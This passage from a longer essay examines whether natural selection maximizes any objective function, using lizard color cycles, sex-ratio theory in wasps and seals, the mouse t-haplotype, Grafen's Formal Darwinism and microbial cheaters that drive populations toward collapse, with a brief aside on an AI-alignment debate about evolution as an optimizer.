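| 9 | 68.8 | 12.8 | 18.4 |
| 18 | 8.4 | 13.1 | 78.6 |
| 24 | 2.4 | 64.3 | 33.2 |

Orange peaks in generation 9 and yellow in generation 18, and by generation 24 most males are blue again. Average fitness stays at exactly 1 because whatever one color gains from another, the other loses. If the fitnesses had stayed fixed at their generation 0 values, the first round of selection would have raised the average to 1.016, as the variance rule predicts. But the change in the colors' shares also changes their fitnesses, by just enough to cancel the gain.

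Orange males spread while blue males are common, even though this later allows yellow males to spread. A planner that wanted orange to last could keep yellow males out, or limit orange before it became common enough for yellow males to exploit, but selection responds only to current fitness.

In this run each circuit swings wider than the last, because the shares change in jumps and overshoot. If births and deaths happen continuously, the replicator equation becomes

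rate of change of a share = share × (fitness − average fitness),

and the same payoffs then produce a closed loop. The reason is that the three fitnesses always add up to 3 and the average is always 1, so the three proportional growth rates add up to zero. The product *o* × *b* × *y* therefore never changes, and the population travels around a curve on which this product is constant until it is back where it began.

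No function of the population's state can keep rising all the way around such a loop, because it would need two different values at the starting point. A function can stay constant around the loop, as the product does, but then it can't explain why the population moves. Adding the date to the function would make it rise, but only because time passes.

The real population returned only roughly to the same mixture of colors, so the strict proof applies to the model and not to the field data. The field data are still evidence against any smooth function of the color frequencies that should have risen substantially in each of the four years.

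### Cycles that wind inward

Changing one number in the model makes the population spiral in toward one third of each color. Let the fitness of a male among rivals of his own color be 0.5 instead of 1, perhaps because they compete for the same females in the same way. Orange's fitness is then 0.5 plus blue's share, blue's is 0.5 plus yellow's share, and yellow's is 0.5 plus orange's share. From the same start, orange goes from 20 percent to 28 and then 37, while blue falls from 60 to 54 and then 46. The colors still take turns, but each swing is smaller than the last.

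This time a Lyapunov function exists. The product of the shares rises every generation, from 0.0240 to 0.0273 to 0.0295, toward its maximum of 1/27 (about 0.0370), where the shares are equal. It measures how close the population is to its final mixture. If that mixture were unequal, we would raise each share to the power of its final value before multiplying, so we have to know the final mixture before we can write the function.

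This product is neither an individual lizard's fitness nor the population's average fitness, and it can rise while the average falls. If orange aggression also killed some of every type's young, all three fitnesses would shrink by the same factor, 1 − *o*/2. A common factor cancels out of the replicator equation, so the shares would follow the same path and the product would rise as before, but average fitness would fall from 0.70 to 0.63 over the first four generations.

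Finding a Lyapunov function is therefore weak evidence that a process optimizes anything. Mathematicians have proved that every rest point to which a system reliably returns has such a function, including the room temperature that a cooling cup of coffee approaches.

Sinervo and Calsbeek (2006), in *The Developmental, Physiological, Neural and Genetical Causes and Consequences of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, distinguish two versions of the rock-paper-scissors game. In the "true" version, a rare type beats one common type and loses to the other. In the "apostatic" version, a common type loses to both rare ones. They explain that the cycle spirals outward when being common is an advantage and inward when being rare is. Their estimates, based on the number of offspring each male sired, put the lizards close to the true version.

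Friedman and colleagues reached a different answer with a broader measure. They fitted the replicator equation to yearly counts of adult males, which also reflect how many hatchlings survive. Each color did worst when it was common, as in the apostatic version. With average weather and crowding, the population would spiral in to about 38 percent orange, 40 percent blue and 22 percent yellow within five to eight years, even from a lopsided start.

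The colors keep cycling anyway, which Friedman and colleagues attribute to changes in summer heat and population density. These changes shift the payoffs so much that in many years one color would disappear at equilibrium. They describe the population as "chasing" a target that moves erratically. In 1999 the researchers had also stocked three other outcrops, each with an excess of a different color. Within ten generations all three were cycling roughly in step with the original population, which suggests that shared weather sets the timing of the cycles. A function that measures distance from this year's equilibrium may therefore rise this year but be the wrong function next year, because the equilibrium will have moved.

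In earlier models, selection acted on three variants of a single gene, one for each color. But in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) compared the DNA of orange, blue and yellow males and found only two main variants, one for orange and a dominant one for blue. Nearly all yellow males carried the blue variant. The researchers propose that a male with this variant turns blue if he gets a territory and yellow if he doesn't. Some yellow males do turn blue late in the season when a territory opens up.

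If they are right, part of each year's change in color comes from how individual males develop, not from selection, which requires heritable differences. The new model also fits the field data better in other ways. One version cycles every six generations, while the old three-variant model takes 44. In simulated populations of 100 lizards, the old model lost a variant in 91 percent of runs, but the new one lost a variant in only 3 percent when 40 percent of the males with the blue variant became yellow. The argument about loops is unaffected, because it does not depend on what brings a population back to an earlier state.

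### When selection does follow an optimization principle

Many biologists predict what will evolve by assuming that selection maximizes some quantity, such as lifetime offspring. In *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996) worked out exactly when this method is valid. They define the fitness of a type X in an environment E as the long-run growth rate X would have in E while still rare. The environment is everything outside an individual that affects its survival and reproduction, including other members of its species. A population of one type creates an environment in which that type's own growth rate is zero, and a new type can invade if its growth rate there is positive.

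An optimization principle, in their sense, is a function ψ (psi) of the type alone such that evolution maximizes ψ whatever set of types happens to be available. They proved that one exists if and only if one can find ψ and a function φ (phi) of the environment alone such that

sign[fitness(X, E)] = sign[ψ(X) + φ(E)].

One can read ψ as a type's ability to cope and φ as the quality of the environment. The formula gives only whether fitness is positive, negative or zero, so the sum need not equal the growth rate. It requires the environment to affect fitness in an effectively one-dimensional, monotone way, meaning a single scale must rank environments from worse to better for every type.

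Once type X has filled the environment, its growth is zero, so φ must equal −ψ(X). A newcomer Y then has positive fitness exactly when ψ(Y) is greater than ψ(X). Conversely, if some ψ is higher for the winner in every possible pair of types, we can define the quality of each environment as −ψ of the type that creates it, and the formula follows.

For example, suppose microbes compete for a single food, and each type's daily growth rate is *aR* − *m*, where *R* is the amount of food in the water, *a* is the growth the type gets from each unit and *m* is its daily death rate. Growth is positive when *R* is greater than *m*/*a*, so φ is *R* and ψ is −*m*/*a*. A fast type with *a* = 0.10 and *m* = 0.20 needs 2 units of food to maintain its population, while a thrifty type with *a* = 0.05 and *m* = 0.05 needs only 1.

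With 10 units of food, the fast type grows by 0.80 a day and the thrifty type by 0.45. But the fast type multiplies until it has eaten the food down to 2 units, where it stops growing. The thrifty type still grows by 0.05 a day at that level, so it invades and eats the food down to 1 unit, where the fast type shrinks by 0.10 a day and dies out. The type that can survive on the least food always wins, so a third type that needed only half a unit would displace the thrifty one.

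Selection does have an objective function in this example, though not the obvious one. Growth with plentiful food would predict the wrong winner, and growth in the actual environment returns to zero after every takeover. The environment also gets steadily worse. Metz and colleagues prove that every optimization principle has a matching "Verelendungs" principle (from the German for impoverishment), under which evolution minimizes the quality of the environment.

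One of their own examples involves birds that compete for nest sites. Suppose there are 100 sites, half of all birds survive each winter, and each bird that gets a site raises three young. Each spring 200 birds then compete for the sites. If a type that raises four young takes over, 250 birds compete. Selection has maximized the number of young per nesting bird, and as a result a bird's chance of getting a site has fallen from one half to two fifths.

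The type that wins can also depend on whether crowding reduces births or increases deaths. In another of their models, an animal that matures later has a higher birth rate, equal to its age at maturity minus one, but runs a greater risk of dying before it breeds. If young and old both die at a rate of 0.25 in uncrowded conditions, and crowding only reduces births, selection favors maturing at age 5. If crowding instead kills young and old alike, their equations give an age of about 3.1. Both cases have an optimization principle, but selection maximizes lifetime offspring in the first and the growth rate in the second.

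No ψ is possible for the lizards, just as no fixed numbers could fit three alleles that beat one another in a circle. The environments cannot be ranked either, because a population full of blue males is good for an orange male and bad for a yellow one. A population full of orange males is good for a yellow male and bad for a blue one.

This remains true when the cycle spirals inward. The product of the shares ranks whole populations by their mix of types, but an optimization principle would have to rank the types themselves.

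The theorem doesn't establish how often nature meets the condition. Its discoverers suspect that optimization principles are common in published models mainly because modelers choose simple feedback between a population and its environment. *When does evolution optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann 2008), the journal version, concludes that the approach works only when this feedback is of "a particularly simple kind". The analysis assumes that offspring closely resemble their parents, and it leaves out the genetic obstacles that kept the sickle-cell population from consisting entirely of carriers. Even when a ψ exists, a population limited to small mutations can get stuck on a local peak. On the other hand, the condition is strict because ψ must work for every possible set of types. Without yellow, ranking orange above blue would predict the outcome correctly if orange beats blue at every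 frequency.

In 2004, the philosopher André Ariew and the geneticist Richard Lewontin made a related argument against treating fitness as a single number. They argued that Darwin's idea of fitness, how well an organism suits its conditions of life, differs from the reproductive rates in population genetics, and that no one formula turns facts about organisms into a number that always predicts which type will increase. One difficulty is timing, because a type that has its offspring early can overtake a type that has more of them later if the population is growing, but early breeding can be a disadvantage if it is shrinking. The theorem supports their doubt about a universal number, but it also identifies cases where a single number is enough, such as the microbes with one food.

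### Whether a cycle rules out a target

One writer on AI alignment used the lizards to argue that evolution has no fixed target. A ball rolling down a mountain against heavy friction comes to rest at a low point, and every position on the mountain can be ranked by height. In an amusement-park river, underwater fans push rafts around a level loop. Any short stretch could pass for a downhill slope, but the whole loop could not, because the rafts return to their starting height. The writer reasoned that if selection moved populations across a fixed landscape, no population could evolve in a circle. Lizard populations do, so the direction of selection must depend on the evolving creatures as well as on their surroundings.

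A respondent brought up AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The best tactics keep changing but the objective, checkmate, stays the same, as with the Go program in the moth dispute. By the same reasoning, one could say that evolution's objective is always inclusive fitness. AlphaZero became very strong instead of going in circles, but the respondent pointed out that nothing in the method guarantees this. The first writer conceded that similar training on another game could go in circles, and became much less confident.

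The concession was partly right. Imagine a program that learns rock-paper-scissors by always switching to the move that beats its latest version. It goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The rules for winning stay the same, so a cycle doesn't prove that a process lacks a fixed standard for success. But because the program returns to its starting move, no measure of its skill could rise at every step, so a fixed rule for who wins each contest is not enough to give the whole process an objective function.

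Chess training avoids this cycling largely because chess skill nearly meets the theorem's condition. A player who beats strong opponents will usually beat weak ones, so one rating predicts most results, whereas no such rating exists for lizard colors.

The respondent also asked how the cycles bore on the argument about AI. People who cite evolution as a warning usually point out that humans care about love, friendship and beauty rather than leaving copies of their genes. The respondent described the drives behind these concerns as stable outcomes of early human evolution. If that is right, the lizards' cycle does not count against the warning. The first writer answered that they had meant to question a definition of "optimizer", not to refute the warning.

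## Wasps, mice and the question of whose fitness counts

The success of a lizard's throat color depended on the colors around it. Similarly, the value of a son or daughter depends on the balance of the sexes, because a son's value depends on how many other males there are. Here selection usually leads to a steady outcome that biologists can predict with a formula, but the prediction depends on whether they calculate what is best for the population, the parent or a single gene.

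### Why there are so many males

In one population of elephant seals that Dawkins describes, 4 percent of the males accounted for 88 percent of the copulations. The other males ate about as much as the rest of the herd put together, and few of them bred. A population with fewer males would grow faster. If each female raises four young, 50 females and 50 males produce 200 young, while 80 females and 20 males produce 320, as long as 20 males can fertilize all the females.

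R. A. Fisher explained in 1930 why selection does not produce the second population. Each of the 320 young has one mother and one father, so the 80 females have four young each on average and the 20 males have 16. A son therefore gives his parents four times as many grandchildren as a daughter does, and any heritable tendency to produce sons spreads. The advantage shrinks as males become more common and vanishes when the sexes are equally numerous. If males become the majority, daughters give their parents more grandchildren and selection favors producing them.

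In *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* (1967), the British biologist William Hamilton restated this argument before looking for its exceptions. He noted that it holds even if a few males monopolize the females. If one male in ten fathers all the young, a son has a 90 percent chance of leaving no offspring and a 10 percent chance of leaving ten times the average, so sons and daughters leave the same number of offspring on average. In some bark beetles, up to eight females join one male in the chamber he cuts, yet half of the young are male and many males die without mating.

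Strictly, Fisher's argument predicts equal investment in the two sexes. If a son took twice as many resources to rear as a daughter, parents would produce two daughters for every son. Honeybees are an extreme case, since a hive may raise only half a dozen new queens in a season but hundreds or thousands of drones. Dawkins attributes this to swarming. Each new queen means the hive will lose several thousand workers, which leave with a queen to found another colony, so the hive may invest as much in its few queens as in all its drones.

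In the seal example, selection lowers the number of young per 100 adults from 320 to 200, so the population's output is not the objective function. No fixed score for the parents' strategies could predict which one spreads either, because each can spread when it is rare. If everyone else has 40 percent sons, a rare type with 60 percent sons gets about 8 percent more grandchildren than average, and a rare type with 40 percent sons has the same advantage if everyone else has 60 percent. Once the sexes are equal in number, every mixture of sons and daughters is equally good for a parent. Dawkins points out that an even ratio is therefore stable but not, strictly speaking, the optimum.

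### Mothers that share a patch

Fisher's argument assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population. Hamilton considered insects for which this is false. In his model, *n* mothers lay equal numbers of eggs on one isolated host, such as a fly pupa. Their offspring mate with one another there, and only the mated daughters leave to find new hosts. He measured a mother's success by adding the number of her daughters to the number of females her sons fertilize. He then looked for an "unbeatable" share of sons, one that no mother could improve on while the others kept to it. The answer is

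unbeatable share of sons = (*n* − 1) ÷ 2*n*.

For ten mothers this gives 45 percent, close to Fisher's one half, and for two mothers it gives 25 percent. For one it gives zero, so a lone mother should produce only enough sons to fertilize all her daughters.

An example with two mothers that each lay 20 eggs shows why the answer is 25 percent sons. Each score below is the number of daughters a mother has plus the number of matings her sons get.

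| First mother's sons | Second mother's sons | First mother's score | Second mother's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 6 | 5 | 29.8 | 28.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 43.3 | 24.7 |

If nearly all mothers have ten sons, a mother with five scores less than her neighbor on the same host. But she scores more than mothers on other hosts, who score 20, so her type spreads. When both mothers on a host have five sons, neither gains by having one more or one fewer. Both would do better with one son each, and a planner acting for both would choose that. Selection would not keep a population at one son each, because a mother with five sons would score higher, at 43.3.

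Extra sons add little to a mother's fitness here because brothers compete for mates. When both mothers have five sons, each son has three mates on average. A sixth son would add only about 0.8 matings to his mother's total, since most of his mates would otherwise have mated with his brothers. That is less than the 1 she would have gained from the daughter he replaces.

Hamilton had given a general method for counting effects on relatives in 1964. Suppose a rare gene makes an animal give up *c* young of its own so that a relative can raise *b* more. Each of the lost young had a one-half chance of inheriting the gene, so the act costs *c*/2 copies. The relative carries the same gene by descent with a probability equal to their relatedness, *r*, and passes it to half its young, so the act gains *rb*/2 copies. The gene spreads if

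*rb* > *c*,

which biologists call Hamilton's rule. In other words, the act must raise the animal's inclusive fitness, as it did for the bird that gave up one chick so that her sister could raise three more.

### How well real wasps match the formula

Hamilton listed more than two dozen insects and mites in which brothers usually mate with sisters, and nearly all have far more females than males. In the mite *Acarophenax tribolii*, a typical brood has one male and fourteen females, and they mate inside their mother's body. Bark beetles allow a comparison because closely related species mate in different ways. In a species whose young mate before leaving home, 21 of 196 beetles were male, compared with 26 of 58 in a species whose adults bore out of the wood and pair up elsewhere.

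John Werren ran a more demanding test in 1980 with *Nasonia vitripennis*, a small wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. Sometimes a second female lays in a pupa that already contains another's eggs. If she adds only a few, her sons will compete mostly with the first female's sons instead of with each other, so she should produce a larger share of sons. The proportion of sons closely followed the predicted curve. Later experiments showed that a mother responds mainly to the eggs already there and less to the presence of other females, and that she does not change her share of sons according to whether she mated with a brother or a stranger, although the theory predicts a small difference.

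That difference comes from the way wasps inherit their genes. Fertilized eggs become daughters and unfertilized eggs become sons, so inbreeding makes daughters more closely related to their mother but leaves her sons' relatedness unchanged. The formula then needs a correction:

share of sons = [(*n* − 1) ÷ 2*n*] × [(1 + *F*) ÷ (1 + 2*F*)],

where *F* measures inbreeding and runs from 0 to 1. With two mothers and an *F* of 0.2, the predicted share falls from 25 percent to 3/14, or about 21 percent.

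Pollinating fig wasps seemed ideal for testing this because only one or a few females enter a fig, and their offspring mate inside it. In Panama in the 1980s, Allen Herre found both expected patterns. The proportion of sons was higher when more mothers shared a fig, and lower in more inbred species. His results became one of the theory's best-known successes.

*Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* (2022) argues that biologists have exaggerated how close this fit is. In the review's 36 data sets from 25 species, the share of sons rises with the number of mothers, but less than the theory predicts. Some of the mismatch may come from the data, because researchers tend to undercount the mothers and often more than a tenth of the young die before being counted. Part of the adjustment may also happen only because crowded females lay fewer eggs. The wasps typically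 lay most of their sons first and then mostly daughters. Suppose a female lays 20 sons followed by 180 daughters when she is alone. If crowding stops her after 100 eggs, her share of sons rises from 10 to 20 percent, even if she detects nothing about her competitors. In about half the species studied, females also increase the number of sons they lay when others are present.

This simple rule captures most of the available benefit. In a population where all other mothers produce equal numbers of sons and daughters, a lone mother with 10 percent sons gains 80 percent in fitness, because nine tenths of her brood, rather than half, are daughters that leave the fig. According to the same review, the further gain from adjusting the ratio to the number of mothers is much smaller. Hamilton's formula describes roughly where selection has brought these wasps. A wasp can come close to it by laying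 her sons first, without representing the formula or even the number of her rivals.

Still, mothers in these species behave much as if they were trying to maximize their inclusive fitness. This behavior depends on the mother's genes controlling the sex of her young.

### Genes that spread at the body's expense

The unbeatable sex ratio changes when something other than the mother controls it. Hamilton considered species in which males have an X and a Y chromosome, sons inherit their father's Y, and daughters inherit his X. A mutation on a father's Y that helps Y-bearing sperm outcompete X-bearing sperm can therefore spread by producing extra sons, while a mutation on his X can spread by producing extra daughters. For the same animals, with two mothers to a patch, the unbeatable share of sons is 25 percent if the mothers' genes control it, 50 percent if the fathers' Y chromosomes do, and about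 7 percent if the fathers' X chromosomes do.

If mating takes place across the whole population, nothing stops the Y mutation. Hamilton started with one male in 1,000 carrying a Y that is passed to all his offspring, so that he has only sons, and assumed that every female has two young. By the fifteenth generation, the expected number of females was below one. Selection favors genes on other chromosomes that disable the Y, because daughters have become rare and leave more offspring on average than sons. These suppressors slow the mutation but do not stop it. Hamilton suggested that past conflicts of this kind might help explain why Y chromosomes have so few active genes.

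*The paternal-sex-ratio chromosome of Nasonia* (Werren, 1991) describes an extra chromosome that travels in the sperm of *Nasonia*, the wasp whose mothers matched the predictions so well. After fertilization, it causes all the father's other chromosomes to condense into a useless mass, leaving only itself and the mother's set. The egg, which would have become a daughter, instead develops into a son that carries the extra chromosome but none of the father's other genes.

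The extra chromosome spreads in a freely mixing population if mothers fertilize more than half their eggs. Suppose they fertilize 70 percent. The other 30 percent become normal sons whichever male the mother mated with, but if she mated with a carrier, the 70 percent she fertilized become carrier sons. As long as carriers are rare, the ratio of carriers to normal males therefore multiplies by 70/30, or about 2.3, each generation. When the wasps mate in small separate groups, carriers compete more with one another, which limits the spread.

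The best-studied case in mammals is the *t*-haplotype of the house mouse, a group of genes on chromosome 17 that mice inherit as a block. A male with one copy would normally pass it to half his young, but he often passes it to 90 percent or more. Some of its genes make products that impair all his sperm, and another makes a product that protects the sperm carrying the block. Females pass it on at the normal rate. In many versions, embryos with two copies die, and in others males with two copies are sterile.

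If male carriers pass the block to 90 percent of their young, female carriers pass it to 50 percent, and embryos with two copies die, the block spreads until two thirds of adults carry it. When carriers are rare, they almost always mate with mice that lack the block, so they lose almost no embryos. They pass it on at an average rate of 70 percent instead of the usual 50, so the number of carriers grows by 40 percent a generation. Once two thirds of adults carry the block, it is in 60 percent of sperm and a third of eggs, so a fifth of all embryos inherit two copies and die.

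Selection has therefore reduced the average chance of survival from 1 to 0.8. The *t*-haplotype is a single inherited unit with fixed effects, and average fitness was supposed to rise reliably in that setting. But the proofs of that result assume that a parent passes on its two copies equally often, and the *t*-haplotype violates this assumption. While carriers are rare, the covariance between fitness and the haplotype in Price's equation is zero, so the haplotype's whole increase in frequency comes from the second term, the difference between parents and their offspring.

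Mice without the block don't lose embryos to it, and most of a carrier's other genes would also do better without it. Real populations have fewer carriers than this calculation predicts, and selection among groups is one proposed explanation.

### Trying to prove that organisms maximize

Alan Grafen, who also defended Fisher's theorem, has tried to establish when biologists may treat an organism as if it were maximizing something. His Formal Darwinism project links the Price equation, applied to gene frequencies, to a model from economics that consists of a set of available strategies and a quantity to be maximized. An organism behaves optimally if no available strategy would achieve more of that quantity than the one it uses. In the simplest version, the quantity is the organism's expected number of offspring relative to the population average.

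Grafen proved four links between natural selection and optimization, which Birch sets out. Birds that could lay four or five eggs, where five is better, can illustrate these links.

- If all the birds lay five, there are no fitness differences for selection to act on, and no available alternative would spread.
- If all the birds lay four, there are again no differences, but a bird that laid five would have an advantage if one appeared.
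- If some lay four and some lay five, each gene's frequency changes according to its covariance with fitness.
- If there are no differences to act on and no alternative would spread, then every bird must already be laying five.

The proofs assume no mutation and fair inheritance, which excludes the *t*-haplotype. They also assume that all organisms face the same environment and, in the original version, that one organism's fitness does not depend on what others do. In 2006 Grafen extended the links to social behavior and found that they hold if the quantity being maximized is inclusive fitness. Frequency dependence remains a problem. Andy Gardner and John Welch suggested treating the current mix of traits as part of the shared environment. We can then say which strategy is best now, but the answer may change as the population responds, as it does for parents when males are scarce.

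Birch objects that the links can't be used to predict where a population will settle. At the sickle-cell equilibrium, the gene's frequency has stopped changing, although most people lack the fittest trait. Under Grafen's definitions there is still room for selection, because a gene that gave everyone the carriers' protection could in principle spread. A population made up entirely of carriers does meet Grafen's conditions for optimality, since everyone has the best trait, but only for one generation. The links also hold in a population that goes through a rock-paper-scissors cycle forever.

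Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, ask whether proving these links between selection and optimality helps the biologists it is meant for. People who study animal behavior assume that selection has had a wide range of variants to work with and that the genetic system has not prevented the best one from taking over. The links would hold even if both assumptions were false, so proving the links gives no reason to believe either assumption.

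Grafen has raised several of the awkward cases himself. He conceded that the links do not specify when to expect a population to become optimal, and that doing so would require further assumptions about how populations change. He also granted that cases like the carriers may "call into question the meaning and value of the links". But he regards such cases as exceptional and maintains that there is "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization". He also suggests that the links meet biologists' needs where they apply substantively, and not just because their "if" clause is false.

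Okasha and Paternotte reply that this cannot separate ordinary cases from exceptional ones. In any population, the organisms are all optimal, all equally suboptimal, or unequal, so exactly one of the first three links has a true "if" clause and the other two hold trivially. They also doubt that exceptions are rare, since interactions between genes are common. They argue that if research that assumes maximization keeps succeeding, that success is what justifies the assumption.

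The critics seem right that the links do not show that selection makes organisms optimal. The project does better at identifying which quantity organisms would maximize if they maximized anything. Okasha and Paternotte show that any quantity satisfying the third link can differ from fitness only by a constant. They suggest reading the links as axioms that a definition of fitness must satisfy, and count the argument for inclusive fitness among the project's achievements.

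### What an optimality model tests

John Maynard Smith had defended biologists' practice on different grounds in 1978. An optimality model needs assumptions about which traits are possible, what quantity selection maximizes, and how the traits are inherited. When a prediction fails, he argued, biologists reject one of these assumptions rather than the idea that nature optimizes, which the model takes for granted. Biologists can use the models to learn about constraints and the conditions under which a trait evolved.

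The sex-ratio studies fit this description. Hamilton's first formula used the simplest assumptions about inheritance. Accounting for how wasps inherit their genes lowered the predicted share of sons for two mothers from 25 percent to about 21. Fig wasps still produced more daughters than predicted, which led researchers to examine the order in which they lay their eggs.

If researchers can always add another constraint when a prediction fails, no result can count against optimization. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made a similar complaint in 1979 about biologists who replace each failed adaptive story with a new one. The best protection is to require each new constraint to predict something else. For instance, if fig wasps lay their sons first, anything that cuts a clutch short should raise its share of sons, even when no other mother is present.

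Maynard Smith's defense also implies that the success of these models can't show that selection always maximizes something, because the models assume that it does. Birch proposes looking for maximization principles that hold only under particular conditions. A trait close to the optimum would then be evidence that those conditions existed in the organism's past.

### How to weight the copies

Dawkins uses sex ratios as his main example of life's "utility function", which he takes to be the survival of DNA. This function does not include the good of the group. Forest trees would get the same sunlight with much less wood if they all stayed short, but a slightly taller tree would then shade its neighbors, so selection makes them all taller. Male seals that never breed are a similar waste. Selection produces both because it favors genes that leave more copies.

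In his words, selection maximizes "the survival of the DNA responsible for the feature you are trying to explain", so the utility function depends on the feature. To explain how a mouse's eye works, one counts copies of the genes that build eyes. To explain why a carrier's normal sperm swim badly, one counts copies of the *t*-haplotype. To explain a gene that restored those sperm, one would count copies of that gene. As with cheetahs and antelopes, an increase in one count can reduce another, but here the competing genes are in the same body.

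Counting copies also requires deciding how much each one matters. In a population with equal numbers of males and females, one father might have eight sons and two daughters, and another might have two sons and eight daughters. The table shows how many copies of a gene each father can expect to pass to his children, depending on which chromosome carries it.

| Where the gene is | 8 sons, 2 daughters | 2 sons, 8 daughters |
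|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chromosome | 5 | 5 |
| Y chromosome | 8 | 2 |
| X chromosome | 2 | 8 |

The fathers tie on the first count, and each wins on one of the other two. Even a correct count of copies can mislead, because a copy's value can depend on whether a son or a daughter carries it. A mother passes the DNA in her mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, to all her children, but her sons normally don't pass it on, so their copies don't help it survive in the long term. For genes on ordinary chromosomes, a copy in a son is worth the same as one in a daughter when the sexes are equal in number, but four times as much when females outnumber males four to one. What selection favors depends on these values, which vary between genes and over time.

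Inheritance and the state of the population determine the weights, so each gene has a definite count that predicts whether it will spread. This is why Hamilton could calculate an unbeatable ratio for each chromosome. But a utility function for evolution as a whole would need a single set of weights for all genes, and a father's X and Y chromosomes require different ones.

In practice the conflict is usually limited. Most of a mouse's genes are on ordinary chromosomes and reach half its young, so the same weights apply to nearly all of them. A mutation that improves hearing helps all the mouse's genes, including the *t*-haplotype if the mouse carries it. Treating the mouse as if it had a single goal therefore usually works. The exceptions tend to involve sperm production, where genes in the same body compete directly to be passed on.

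## Populations that selection drives towards extinction

A mouse population can lose a fifth of its embryos to the *t*-haplotype and still survive. But selection can also keep lowering a population's reproduction until the population dies out. The prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, shows how this starts. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, but two defectors each score less than two cooperators.

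Suppose organisms inherit one of these strategies, meet at random and leave offspring in proportion to their points. If a fraction *x* of them cooperate, then

- a cooperator's average payoff = 3*x*
- a defector's average payoff = 5*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 + 4*x*
- the population's average payoff = 1 + 3*x* − *x*².

Defectors are ahead by 1 + *x* in every mixture, so they always spread. The population's average falls with every step, from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when no one does. Starting with one defector in a hundred, the change takes about a dozen generations:

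| Generation | Cooperators (%) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0 | 2.99 |
| 5 | 88.1 | 2.87 |
| 8 | 58.0 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 25.4 | 1.70 |
| 12 | 2.9 | 1.09 |

If an organism needs 2 points to replace itself, this population at first grows by half each generation. It starts to shrink when cooperators fall below 38 percent, and eventually it halves every generation. The decline doesn't stop defectors from spreading, because their share depends only on relative fitness.

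If each type's payoff had stayed the same, as the variance rule for fixed fitnesses assumes, the change in shares between generations 8 and 9 would have raised average fitness from 2.40 to 2.66. Instead, it falls to 2.08 because both types meet fewer cooperators. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, observes that selection in this game constantly reduces average fitness. Selection still has an objective function in the weak sense, since the share of defectors rises every generation, but increasing that share harms the population.

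The same payoffs could describe Dawkins's forest trees, which grow tall only because their neighbors do. Two neighboring bushes make 3 units of seed each. A tree beside a bush makes 5 and leaves the bush with none, but two trees make only 1 each because they put much of their energy into wood. Bushes therefore evolve into trees, and the vegetation produces a third as much seed as before.

*The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology* (Rankin, Bargum and Kokko, 2007) calls this a "component" tragedy because competition lowers the group's output without destroying it. In a "collapsing" tragedy, the shared resource vanishes, and the group may vanish with it. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane pointed out in 1932 that growing ever taller could eventually drive a plant population to extinction.

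### Bacteria that cheat

*Myxococcus xanthus* is a soil bacterium that survives famine by cooperating. Starving cells gather by the tens of thousands and build fruiting bodies, in which a small minority turn into hardy spores. The cells coordinate this with chemical signals. Some mutant strains cannot make the signals properly and form few or no spores by themselves. But when mixed with normal cells, they respond to the normal cells' signals, and a larger fraction of the mutants than of the normal cells become spores.

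In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, Fiegna and Velicer (2003) tested what happens when such cheaters spread. They mixed each of three cheating strains with a cooperating strain, with cheaters making up 1 percent of the population. According to *MyxoEE-2*, an online account of the experiment, the mixtures then went through five cycles of growth in rich broth, each followed by five days of starvation on agar plates.

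Some cheaters became common and persisted with little effect on total numbers, while others persisted after a severe crash. In some mixtures the crash eliminated the cheaters but not the cooperators, and some populations died out. The crashes happened because the spread of cheaters left few signalers, and a population with few signalers makes few spores. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* notes that cheaters have since spread repeatedly in laboratory experiments with this species, sometimes with large crashes and extinctions.

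One cheater lineage unexpectedly recovered when a mutation turned it into a new cooperator, named Phoenix. Phoenix could make spores without help, displaced the original cooperator, and resisted exploitation by the cheating strain it came from. Selection favored the mutation once it arose, but the danger to the population did not cause it.

A population crash can also help cooperators recover without any new mutation. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* uses a computer model in which cells live in 30 groups and depend on a substance that only cooperators make. When cheaters shrink the population, some groups are left by chance with only cooperators, and these groups regrow.

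Cheating need not reduce a population's size much. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, studied yeast that releases an enzyme to break table sugar into simpler sugars. About 99 percent of these sugars drift away from the cell that made the enzyme, so cells without the enzyme gene can eat what their neighbors produce. When these cheaters invaded, the cooperators that make the enzyme settled at about 9 percent of the population, which was only about 3 percent smaller than a population of cooperators alone.

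However, the mixed populations were much less able to survive a shock. The researchers normally diluted each culture 667-fold every day. When they diluted six cooperator populations and six mixed ones 32,000-fold for one day, all six cooperator populations recovered and all six mixed ones died. After the shock, the mixed populations had too few food-producing cells to recover. Selection had made them more vulnerable while barely changing their size, so counting the cells beforehand would not have revealed the danger.

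Cooperators can even become a larger share of a yeast population as it dies out. At very low densities they grow slightly faster than cheaters, because each keeps a little of the food it makes, but neither type grows fast enough to make up for the daily dilution.

### Evolutionary suicide

Mathematical models show when selection alone can drive a population extinct. *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity* (Dieckmann and Ferrière, 2004) defines evolutionary suicide as a series of mutations, each favored by selection, that takes a population across a boundary beyond which it cannot persist. It describes a model of body size by Mats Gyllenberg and Kalle Parvinen, in which larger animals suffer less from competition with smaller ones but have fewer young past a certain size. The model also includes an Allee effect, meaning that animals do worse when their population is sparse, for instance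 because they have trouble finding mates.

If all the animals are the same size and live at density *N*, each one contributes to population growth at the rate

*bN* ÷ (1 + *N*) − *d* − *aN*.

Here *b* is the birth rate when mates are plentiful, *d* is the ordinary death rate, and *aN* is the extra loss from competition. For illustration, let *d* be 0.4 and *a* be 0.1. As the animals evolve to be larger, *b* falls, with these results:

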